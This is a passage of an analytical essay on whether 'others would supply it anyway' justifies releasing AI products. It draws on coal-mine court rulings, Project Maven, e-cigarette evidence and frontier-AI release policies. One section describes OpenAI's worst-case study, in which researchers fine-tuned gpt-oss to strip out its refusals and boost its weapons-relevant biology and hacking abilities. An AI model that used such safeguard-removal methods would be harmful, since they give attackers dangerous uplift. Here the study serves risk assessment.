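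Suppose a small seller withdraws 15 units from a market where people buy 1,000, nearly all from other sellers. If the price elasticity is 1 for supply and −0.5 for demand, a 1% price rise leads other sellers to produce about 10 more units and buyers to want 5 fewer, which closes the gap. Other sellers therefore replace two thirds of the withdrawn units, and the remaining third are not sold.

The general formula follows from the condition that supply equals demand. Let *x* be the seller's own output, *S*(*P*) what everybody else supplies at price *P*, and *D*(*P*) what people buy at that price. Then *S*(*P*) + *x* = *D*(*P*). If *x* falls by one unit, the price must rise by 1 / (*S*′ − *D*′), where *S*′ and *D*′ are the slopes of the two curves. Other sellers then add *S*′ / (*S*′ − *D*′) units. For a seller with a small share of the market, this comes to

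*e*(supply) / (*e*(supply) + |*e*(demand)|).

Kuhn's formula for an extra job applicant gives the complement of this result, the share that others do not replace. For a seller with a large market share *s*, one multiplies *e*(supply) by (1 − *s*), because fewer other sellers are left to respond. With the same elasticities, others would replace only half of what a company with half the market withholds. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a weaker excuse for a market leader than for a minor firm.

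Critics of the coal industry call its version of the argument the "drug dealer's defence". An article in The Conversation points out that the defence works for real street dealers. Dealing takes little skill and pays more than the minimum wage, so when the police arrest one dealer, another soon takes his place at about the same cost. In the formula, *e*(supply) is very large and the replaced share is close to one. But coal mines differ in cost, so if a cheap mine closes, its replacement is likely to be more expensive and to need a higher price, at which customers buy less coal. Most big banks and insurers also refuse to back new coal, which makes replacement harder.

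Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated the rate of replacement for oil in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (2014). The pipeline was meant to carry crude oil from Canada to American refineries. They calculated that each extra barrel produced because of it would lower the world price slightly, which would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels and lead other producers to cut back by about 0.4. By the same reasoning, if Canada withheld a barrel, other producers would replace only about 40% of it. This estimate comes from a model and depends on elasticities that are hard to measure, but it is well below the 100% that the defence assumes.

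The same threshold applies to this share as to George's chance of being replaced. Shipping reduces harm only if the share is greater than *a*/*b*, the careful product's harm per use divided by the careless one's. If the share is two thirds, shipping a product that is half as harmful as its rivals reduces harm, but shipping one that is only 30% less harmful increases it.

### Where AI differs from coal

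Some AI products are like street dealing in that a supplier who quits is easily replaced. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, and build a companion chatbot on it. Copying the software costs almost nothing, and a small team can do the rest of the work quickly. If a careful company declines to make another such chatbot, others will probably make up nearly all of the lost supply.

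Training a frontier model is more like opening a mine, since few companies can do it and it requires scarce chips, electricity and researchers. But unlike ore left in the ground, the chips and researchers that one company decides not to use are available to its rivals. Those rivals may therefore replace more of the training it gives up than one would expect from their small number.

The formula also applies only to products with a price, and many chatbots are free. When a free product disappears, its users switch only if they find another one good enough to bother with, and no price rises to attract new suppliers. A developer then has to estimate directly how many users would go to each rival and how many would do without. The elasticities of 1 and −0.5 are only illustrative, so the resulting two thirds is not an estimate for AI.

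Differences in quality are a bigger problem. A steelmaker can replace a tonne of coking coal with a similar tonne from another mine, but a thousand copies of a weak model may be unable to find a security flaw that one strong model can. If a company withholds the strongest model, nobody else supplies its most dangerous abilities until a rival catches up, and the rival may then replace them almost completely. So for frontier models, how soon others would catch up matters more than how much they would supply.

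### The argument in court

Coal companies have made this argument in court for years. In 2012, in a case about the Wandoan mine, the Land Court of Queensland accepted that other mines would supply the coal if this one didn't, so approving it would make no difference to the climate. The court took the same approach to the Alpha and Carmichael mines over the next few years. Carmichael shipped its first coal in 2021.

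The New South Wales Land and Environment Court broke with this approach in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019). The company wanted to dig 21 million tonnes of coal from an open pit over 16 years. Its expert said that if Australian mines did not meet the demand for coking coal, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Brian Preston, the chief judge, replied that this was not certain and that the company had given no evidence about the prices and competing supplies that would determine whether it happened. He added that poorer countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines.

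Preston also argued on moral grounds that if a mine's effects are unacceptable, they do not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine elsewhere might have the same effects. Unlike his point about evidence, this argument would apply even if the company had proved that replacement was likely. A consequentialist would reject it because it leaves out what refusing the mine would achieve. Preston did not need it to decide the case, since he refused the mine mainly for its effects on the valley and the people living there, and treated emissions as a further reason.

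Queensland's Land Court changed course in 2022, when Waratah Coal wanted to open a mine whose coal would release 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Waratah argued that its high-quality coal would displace dirtier coal and so benefit the climate, which is almost exactly the safer-alternative argument. Fleur Kingham, the court's president, found that the coal would mostly compete with other high-quality coal, which has similar emissions. She could not tell how much coal it would displace, but she rejected the claim that the mine would make no difference and recommended against it. Waratah had compared its coal with the worst on the market instead of the coal its customers would otherwise have bought. An AI company makes the same mistake if it compares its chatbot with the least safe one available when most of its users would otherwise have chosen a safer one.

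Australia's federal courts have been more tolerant. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Environment Council of Central Queensland Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2024), an environmental group challenged the environment minister's handling of two coal mine extensions. She had accepted that burning coal harms places such as the Great Barrier Reef, but found that nobody had shown that either extension would increase overall emissions. The trial judge held that she could consider what would happen without the mines. The group lost again on appeal, but the appeal judges thought she had assumed throughout that the mines would go ahead, so they did not decide whether the law allows substitution reasoning. According to Living Wonders' *High Court application* (2024), Australia's High Court then declined to hear the case.

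The minister's second reason was that even if emissions did rise, they would add very little to warming. For one of the mines, Mount Pleasant, her department estimated the extra warming at 0.00024 °C. This reason is separate from the claim that others would supply the coal, and it is the excuse Glover attacked in his example of the bandits and the beans.

Mount Pleasant's opponents took another route to the High Court in 2026, and this time they won. *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the judges ruled three to two that the state planning commission's approval was invalid. The commission had not considered imposing conditions to limit the emissions from burning the coal, nearly all of which would occur after the coal left the mine. *High Court rules on climate change (and it's a win!)* (Bulling, 2026) explains that all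 five judges agreed the commission had properly considered the mine's likely environmental effects. The majority therefore faulted it for not asking whether the mine could do less damage. The same criticism applies to a developer that could make a safer version of its product, regardless of what its rivals would supply.

The English courts have examined the argument most closely. In the *Finch* case of June 2024, the UK Supreme Court held that a planning authority deciding whether to approve an oil well must assess the emissions from burning the oil, because people would inevitably burn it. Three months later, Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, applied that ruling to a proposed coal mine at Whitehaven in north-west England. The developer, which planned to dig about 60 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking, argued that this coal would replace more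 expensive American coal, so a roughly equal amount would stay in the ground in the United States and total emissions would not rise.

An expert for the mine's opponents estimated that burning the Whitehaven coal would release about 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Even if the mine kept 90% as much American coal in the ground, it would add about 22 million tonnes. That is roughly twelve times the emissions the developer expected from running the mine, which it had promised to offset. The claim that the mine would not increase emissions therefore depended on almost perfect substitution, but the planning inspector had found only that the coal would replace American coal "to some extent". The minister agreed with him, yet concluded that the mine would not materially affect emissions and said it didn't matter whether substitution was perfect. Holgate found the reasoning impossible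 to reconcile and quashed the planning permission.

He also pointed out that even if European steelmakers switched to Whitehaven coal, the American mines could sell theirs in Asia, where demand was growing. Winning a customer from a dirty supplier does not reduce its output if it can find another. A careful AI company that draws users away from a careless one faces the same problem, because the careless company still has its model and may cut its price or advertise more to replace the users it lost.

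DLA Piper's case summary, *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Levelling Up* (2024), concludes that a developer may still argue substitution but that the standard of evidence is very high and perhaps impossible to meet. According to Burges Salmon's *Climate change litigation an analysis of the Whitehaven coal mine decision*, the mine's developer had to show substitution "not far short of perfect". A careful AI developer would not need to meet such a strict standard. One tonne of coking coal does about as much damage as another, so *a*/*b* is close to one and almost complete replacement is needed to cancel the harm. A much safer chatbot needs far less replacement, but its developer has to prove the difference in safety, which the coal company never had to do.

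The judges were deciding whether officials had followed particular statutes, so their rulings do not settle the economic question. But companies did well when judges treated replacement as obvious, and much worse once judges asked for evidence of how much coal would be replaced and where the displaced coal would go.

Both Preston and Holgate also considered the example that a refusal sets. At the Whitehaven inquiry, a former British climate diplomat warned that approving the mine would damage Britain's ability to persuade other countries to give up coal. Holgate ruled that the minister had not dealt with this objection properly. The formula leaves out such effects because it assumes other suppliers respond only to price. If some of them would follow the example of a refusal, as in Glover's spirals, the replaced share is lower than the elasticities imply.

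### What happened when careful suppliers left

Google's departure from Project Maven is the best-known refusal in military AI. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to use AI to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and some resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew its contract when it expired in 2019. Palantir, a data analysis company with few reservations about military work, took over much of the project. By 2024 Palantir had a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which helps officers find and choose targets.

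Others clearly replaced Google's work, and the programme grew. It is less clear whether they did so as quickly or as well as Google would have, because nobody can observe the Maven Google would have built. Palantir may have pushed the work towards targeting faster than Google would have, as the older chemist feared the zealot would. The Pentagon may equally have wanted a targeting system all along and would have got one from whichever company held the contract. In February 2025 Google dropped its published promise not to build AI for weapons, so if it had stayed in 2018 as a moderating influence, that influence might have faded too.

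The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 moved much faster. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and on 26 February Amodei publicly refused to drop them. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

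The Pentagon had therefore found a replacement for Claude within hours, but switching would take longer, and Trump allowed up to six months for it. The episode also differs from Maven because Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon, but on terms the Pentagon would not accept.

It is harder to say whether the replacement was more dangerous. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out the same two uses. Critics replied that it allowed all lawful purposes and relied on existing law for much of the protection. Within days OpenAI added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. If OpenAI is right, Anthropic would have gained nothing by dropping its limits to keep out a rival that had similar ones. If the critics are right, the Pentagon got a less restricted supplier, but Anthropic could have prevented this only by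 accepting the terms it objected to. In either case, a careful supplier can't serve as the safer alternative if it drops its safeguards to keep a customer.

Both episodes involve a single powerful customer that was determined to buy. Consumer markets have millions of customers, many of whom may not bother to look for a substitute. Many American states now require pornographic sites to check that their visitors are adults. In most of these states Pornhub, one of the largest sites, complied by blocking local users, while some of its competitors ignored the law. Researchers can therefore measure what users do when a law makes one site leave and its competitors stay.

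In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues used Google search data to study the effect of state age-verification laws. For each state with a law, they weighted other states so that their average matched the state's search trend before the law took effect. This average, called a synthetic control, estimates how searches would have developed without the law. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were about 51% lower than expected. Searches for a large site that did not comply were about 48% higher, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were about 24% higher.

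The percentages have different bases, so they don't show that the other site picked up nearly all the lost traffic. If Pornhub had 100 searches before and the other site had 50, then Pornhub lost 51 and the other site gained 24, which replaces less than half. Searches also measure use imperfectly, because regular visitors may type in the address, and people who reached Pornhub through a VPN had not switched. Even so, the study gives good evidence that when a compliant supplier leaves, some of its users move to suppliers that ignore the rules. This supports the first premise for a chatbot company, though less strongly than if everyone had switched.

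### How long withholding helps

The calculation can include the delay before replacement. Suppose people would use a product for a year, and rivals would eventually replace two thirds of that use but need three months to do so. Over the year, the rivals would replace two thirds of nine months' use, or half the total. Shipping the careful product then reduces harm only if it is less than half as harmful as its rivals. If replacement were immediate, it would only need to be less than two thirds as harmful. Such a delay matters little for a product that people will use for ten years, but a great deal for an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

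For frontier models, the most important delay is often the one before somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. A closed rival can at least monitor its users and block dangerous requests. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run a private copy and train the safeguards out of it, and nobody can recall it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured this lag in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (October 2025), using an index that combines many benchmarks. A year earlier it had put the lag at about a year. The two studies used different methods, so the lag may have shrunk by less than the difference between the two estimates.

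If the lag is about three months, withholding a model can only briefly delay the spread of its abilities. Whether the delay is still worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. When a model can find security flaws in well-protected systems, as OpenAI's Astra can, three months may be enough to fix many of the most important flaws before attackers have a similar tool. It is far too short to rebuild an education system or negotiate a treaty. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, or about half the lag.

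A benchmark average can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Developers can train for the benchmarks people watch. A model that matches the leader on test questions may still do worse on long tasks. The lag in a particular dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, may be longer or shorter than the average lag.

The lag was also measured while leading companies were releasing their models, and followers learn from those releases. They can see which abilities are possible and train their own models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. If the leader kept its model private, followers would lose this help and would probably need longer than three months. A company that argues holding back is useless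 because the lag is short may therefore be relying on a lag that its own releases help shorten.

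## How to judge that a product is safer, and compared with what

The threshold in the last two sections was *a*/*b*, the careful product's rate of harm divided by the careless one's, and we assumed both rates in the examples. A real developer has to measure them, and before it can measure *b*, it has to decide which product to compare its own with.

### The choice of baseline

A hypothetical new companion chatbot seriously harms 4 of every 100,000 users a year, and a regulator's limit for such products is 1 in 100,000. The chatbot fails this absolute test because its risk is four times the limit. It passes the marginal test, which compares it with a product already on sale, because that product harms 20 in 100,000 and switching to the new chatbot cuts a user's risk by four fifths. Both results are correct, so someone determined to use one of the two should pick the new one, but the regulator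 would still have good reason to keep both off the market.

But the marginal result depends on what the new chatbot is compared with. Suppose the market has three chatbots. A careless one harms 20 in every 100,000 people who use it and has 5% of users, a middling one harms 6 and has 35%, and a careful one harms 2 and has 60%. Suppose the new chatbot appeals mainly to cautious people, so that 70% of its users would otherwise have used the careful chatbot, 20% the middling one and 10% none.

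| Baseline | Harmed per 100,000 | Effect of the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The worst product | 20 | 16 fewer |
| The typical product | 4.3 | 0.3 fewer |
| What these users would have chosen | 2.6 | 1.4 more |
| No product | 0 | 4 more |

Even the "typical" figure can be calculated in more than one way. The table averages over users. Averaging over the three products instead gives the careless one as much weight as the popular one. That average is 9.3, and it makes the new chatbot look much better.

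Only the third row measures the effect of the launch, because it compares the risk these users run with the risk they would otherwise have run. That effect also depends on who signs up. If half of them would have used the careless chatbot, 30% the middling one and 20% the careful one, the baseline would be 12.2 and the same product would prevent about eight cases per 100,000 users. A company could therefore prevent more cases by advertising to the customers of its least careful rival, without changing the product.

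The last row is the right comparison for a regulator considering a ban on the whole category, and for users who would otherwise have used no chatbot. Its zero assumes that nobody is harmed by not having a chatbot, which may be wrong. But leaving the row out can be just as misleading. Cigarette companies, for example, compared low-tar brands with ordinary cigarettes, although some of their customers might have quit instead. Nobody can tell whether the unnamed assistant in Slingshot's slides is typical, unusually bad, or the one Ash's users would have chosen.

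Harms this rare are also hard to measure. If 10,000 people use a chatbot for a year and none of them is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000. (With no cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the number of users.) To show a rate below 5 per 100,000, a company would need about 60,000 users and no cases. Before launch, developers have to rely on tests, such as simulated conversations with distressed users or, for a frontier model, exams in dangerous subjects.

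Deliberate misuse needs a different baseline. An attacker would have chosen the most dangerous product available, even if few people use it, so the first and third rows of the table are the same for an attacker.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests, but refusal rates reveal little about what determined attackers could do, because they can train the refusals out of a downloaded copy.

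The researchers therefore acted as an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss, or trained the finished model further, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. It came to refuse almost never, and they found that it kept its general abilities. They also trained one version, which could use a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology relevant to weapons, and another to break into computer systems. OpenAI kept these versions private.

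They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed model of OpenAI's own. The comparison with o3 tested absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, so a model weaker than o3 should fall below it too.

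In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open models. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning barely helped, and gpt-oss still scored below o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

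OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the release decision as two questions, one absolute and one marginal. The absolute question was whether attackers could bring the larger model up to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought the model to that level. The marginal question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI found that it would not, because on most tests another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

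The second answer is less well supported than the first. It relies mainly on gpt-oss as released and without browsing, whereas the fine-tuned version scored highest among the open models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so nobody knows how a fine-tuned gpt-oss would compare with a fine-tuned DeepSeek. They argue that most of the set-up differences favoured gpt-oss, which would make its marginal risk look larger than it was. That is a fair defence, but they admit that they treated test scores as the only thing that matters, and an attacker may care more about which model is easiest to modify.

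The baseline also changed during the study, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. A developer that waits for rivals to release comparable models can report a smaller marginal risk without making its own model safer.

gpt-oss had also passed the absolute test, so OpenAI had a much stronger case for release than the marginal argument that others had already published something as bad. The study does not cover what OpenAI should have done if gpt-oss had reached the High level after a rival's open model had already reached it.

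### Comparison in European and company rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign agree to release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, are acceptable. They set and justify the criteria themselves and must include a safety margin. The test is absolute, so a company cannot pass it by showing that a competitor's model is riskier.

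The Code allows a shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. The July 2025 text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to compare its model with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

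The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

If the new model meets these conditions, the company may skip independent outside evaluation for that risk and need not publish a summary of its report on the model, according to the European Commission's text. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and plans to release them together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may be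 able to argue that Sonnet counts as the safer model.

A company can hardly use this provision to make the safer-alternative argument. It rarely knows enough about a rival's closed model to use that model as a reference, and a reckless rival's model would not qualify because the reference model's risks must be acceptable. The provision's weakness is its exception for older models, which can serve as references without having gone through the full assessment.

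Another clause in the Code relies on comparison alone. Signatories must protect their models against theft, unless a model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense in marginal terms, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the downloadable model does not have to be safe, and as open models improve, companies may stop guarding increasingly powerful systems. If open models trail the leaders by only about three months, as Epoch AI estimated, a leading model could qualify for the exemption soon after its release.

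Meta used to give comparison a larger role. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that might lead to catastrophe. It also limited the policy to outcomes that nobody could already bring about "with existing tools and resources". Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a novice through such an attack. On a literal reading, neither model uniquely enables it, just as neither of Parfit's two gunmen shortened the victim's life. Meta still promised not to release a model that gave attackers significant help until safeguards had reduced the risk. But if other companies' models counted as existing tools, their release could put an outcome outside the policy altogether.

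Meta replaced this policy in April 2026, as it announced in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario. "Uniquely enable" survives only in part of the definition of the highest level, Critical. Meta also changed the baseline, and now asks whether the outcome is possible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". A careless rival's chatbot therefore no longer counts as an existing tool, and its release cannot shrink the list of outcomes that Meta has to prevent. (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google deal with rivals' releases in separate clauses of their policies.)

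Meta applied the new test in July 2026. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was high risk in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology. It released Muse Spark 1.1 after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The decision is sound only if that conclusion is right, but the conclusion concerns Meta's own model and would not change if a rival released a worse one.

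### The ratchet

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of open-weight releases could bring the most capable open models to a dangerous level even if no single release is a clear jump. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the standard can only loosen.

Suppose the riskiest model on the market has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers accept any new model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. The first new release can then carry a risk of 1.1%, the second 1.21% and the third 1.33%. The tenth can carry 2.6% and the twentieth 6.7%. Every developer has followed the rule, and nobody can identify the release that should have been rejected.

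A fixed absolute ceiling limits how far risk can rise over successive releases. With a ceiling of 2%, the seventh release passes at 1.95% and the eighth fails at 2.14%, even though it is only slightly riskier than the seventh. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, recommends a rule of this general kind, under which developers would decide how open to make a model based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. It rejects precedent as a basis for the decision, and relying on precedent is what lets risk keep rising. The European shortcut also has some protection against this rise. A new model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed it, so it should not be able to serve as the reference for the next one. Each comparison has to go back either to a fully assessed model or to one that was on the market before the Code was published.

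The ceiling on risk must not depend on what competitors have released. If a developer sets it at "significant help beyond what existing tools provide" and counts rivals' models among those tools, the ceiling rises whenever a rival releases a more capable model. Meta's new baseline avoids this by excluding general-purpose AI.

A ceiling on each model's risk still doesn't cap the total risk. In the example, the original model and its seven permitted successors each stay below 2%. If they all remain in use and fail independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 11%. Old open-weight models do remain in use, because nobody can recall them. Limiting the total risk would require lowering the ceiling for each model as the number of models grows, and no developer can enforce that on the others.

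Defenders of the safer-alternative argument will point out that a ceiling can also keep out a product safer than one already on sale. If a reckless company is selling a product with a risk of 5%, a 2% ceiling blocks a rival product with a risk of 2.5%. For a consumer chatbot this may be a real loss, since users can't halve their risk by switching. The loss is usually smaller for a frontier model, where the ratchet could do the most damage, because the reckless company's model goes on endangering everyone whether or not a safer one is released.

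### When safety measures postpone failure

All these tests compare products as they are at launch, so they would miss a problem that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise in *AI Safety*. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it would not prevent the fall. If she gets it, she will probably die rather than break a few bones.

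They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. With safety measures, AI can be expected to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. One should not do something that one expects to make things worse.

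It follows that we should not make AI safer. This argument is meant as a puzzle, in which plausible reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, and the challenge for the reader is to say which premise is false.

A safety measure that delays failure can also make the failure more damaging, so it helps only if it divides the chance of failure by more than it multiplies the damage. Suppose an AI system without safety measures would fail early and kill 10,000 people, whereas one with them would fail only once it could kill a million. If both are certain to fail, the safety measures cause a hundred times as many deaths. If the measures reduce the chance of failure to 1%, the expected number of deaths is the same either way, and below 1% the measures reduce expected deaths.

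Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters less frequent is not enough, because the longer the wait, the worse the next disaster will be. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, like hitting a bullseye, while power used at random is enough to do damage. And even if AI strengthens defence as much as attack, attack will sometimes get ahead, and a temporary lead could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they do not show that failure is certain. If it is not certain, the calculation above can support either conclusion.

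Another response is mitigation, which limits the harm when something goes wrong, like softening a climber's fall. The authors accept ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against an expected infection. They doubt it would do much against the worst disasters, because damage is harder to undo than to cause. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber can use them to climb and grab them if she falls. Some AI safeguards also serve both purposes. A company that monitors its model closely can prevent some misuse and shut the model down sooner when something goes wrong.

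A third group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, objects to judging a policy by the first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first disaster larger, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that in AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that preventing early accidents may attract funding and bring the final disaster closer. Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious first failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each later failure. That reply is too quick, because the lessons of one failure might make the next attempt safer. Still, the chance to learn from a larger disaster is a weak reason to favour safety measures that make the first failure larger.

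The argument does not count against safety measures in general. It excludes sterile surgical instruments and aircraft maintenance checklists, because these don't obviously let the thing they protect grow more dangerous. Most safeguards in a therapy chatbot are similar. If a chatbot handles crises well, more people may be using it by the time a fault appears, but the fault itself does not become vastly more destructive.

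A frontier developer is much closer to the climber, since its safety work helps it train and sell ever more powerful models. But the story leaves out the option of telling her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a decision not to build very powerful AI as a reply worth exploring, and a ban on some kinds of research as a possible consequence of their argument. An absolute ceiling is a milder version of this idea. The developer does not go beyond a certain level of capability until it can show that the risk there is acceptable, so its safety measures reduce the current danger without committing it to building more capable models. A developer that compares itself only with its rivals has no such stopping point, so most of the argument still applies to it.

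## Whether a safer product replaces worse ones or adds new users

A developer that knows how harmful its own product and its rivals' products are still has to find out what its users would have done without its product. Let *h*(safer) be the yearly harm per user of the safer product and *h*(worse) that of the worse one (the *a* and *b* of the earlier examples). Let *d* be the share of the safer product's users who would otherwise have used the worse one. Suppose for now that the rest would have used nothing and come to no harm.

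As in the earlier sum, the harm that switchers avoid has to exceed the harm that newcomers suffer, so *d* × (*h*(worse) − *h*(safer)) must be greater than (1 − *d*) × *h*(safer). This simplifies to

*d* > *h*(safer) / *h*(worse).

A product that does 60% less harm per user than its rival reduces total harm only if more than 40% of its users would otherwise have used the rival. Suppose it has a million users and seriously harms 4 in every 100,000, while the rival harms 10. It will harm 40 people. If 30% of its users would otherwise have used the rival and the rest would have used neither, 30 of them would have been harmed without the launch, so the launch raises the number of people harmed by ten. If the share is 50%, the launch lowers the number by ten.

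This is the same threshold as the one for the share of a withheld product that rivals would replace, because the people rivals would serve if the developer held back are the people who count as switchers if it ships. A company therefore can't claim both that rivals would almost completely replace its product and that most of its customers are new to this kind of product, unless those customers were about to take up a rival's version anyway.

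### People who use both, and people who gain

Users who would otherwise have chosen an equally safe product suffer the same harm either way, so they drop out of the sum, and the condition applies to everyone else. If half of the new product's users come from an equally safe rival, the 40% threshold applies to the other half, so only 20% of all users need to come from the worse product.

People who use both products make the condition harder to meet. Suppose the users who come from the worse product cut their use of it by a fraction *r* on average, where *r* is 1 if they all give it up. The condition becomes

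*d* × *r* > *h*(safer) / *h*(worse).

If 60% of users come from the worse product but cut their use of it by only half, the left-hand side is 30%, and a product that needed 40% falls short. This assumes that harm falls in proportion to use, but a smoker who halves the number of cigarettes may reduce the danger by less than half. If spillover leads the safer product's users to use the worse one more than before, *r* is negative and no value of *d* is large enough.

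Newcomers may also be more vulnerable than switchers. Suppose the product that does 40% as much harm as its rival to switchers does twice as much harm to newcomers as to switchers. If the rival does one unit of harm per user, each switcher avoids 0.6 units and each newcomer suffers 0.8, so switchers must make up more than 57% of users for the product to reduce total harm.

The condition counts only harm, but newcomers may also benefit from the product. If the average newcomer gains more than they lose, the launch could be worthwhile even if *d* were zero, but that would be the separate argument from benefits. A company that combines the two arguments can make up for weak evidence about switching by claiming unproven benefits, or vice versa.

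### Quitting with e-cigarettes

E-cigarettes are the best-studied example of a safer product that companies sell as a replacement for a worse one. They heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, instead of burning tobacco, so users inhale far less of the toxic chemicals that make smoking deadly.

The August 2026 version of *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 80 studies of 29,861 adults who smoked. Of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit, 8 to 10 are likely to stop smoking for at least six months. The figure is 6 in 100 for nicotine replacement therapy, such as patches or gum, and 5 in 100 for counselling alone or no help. The reviewers are confident in the comparison with nicotine replacement, which draws on 11 studies of 4,114 people. They are less sure about the comparison with counselling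 or no help, which draws on 11 studies of 7,214 people, because the participants knew which treatment they were getting.

The choice of baseline matters here too. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) quotes the review's lead author, Nicola Lindson, who said that e-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking and that this is the most important comparison for people who still smoke. But it also quotes a respiratory pharmacist, Darush Attar-Zadeh, who points out that the trials used various kinds of nicotine replacement. The trials do not show that vaping is more effective than the best kind, which combines a patch with a faster-acting product and counselling.

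Trials like these help estimate *r* but not *d*, because every participant already uses the worse product, cigarettes, and so they cannot measure how many non-smokers will start vaping. The trials also suggest that *r* is modest. Of every 100 smokers who try to quit with an e-cigarette, 8 to 10 are not smoking six months later. About 5 of them would probably have quit without help, so the e-cigarette accounts for 3 to 5 extra quitters.

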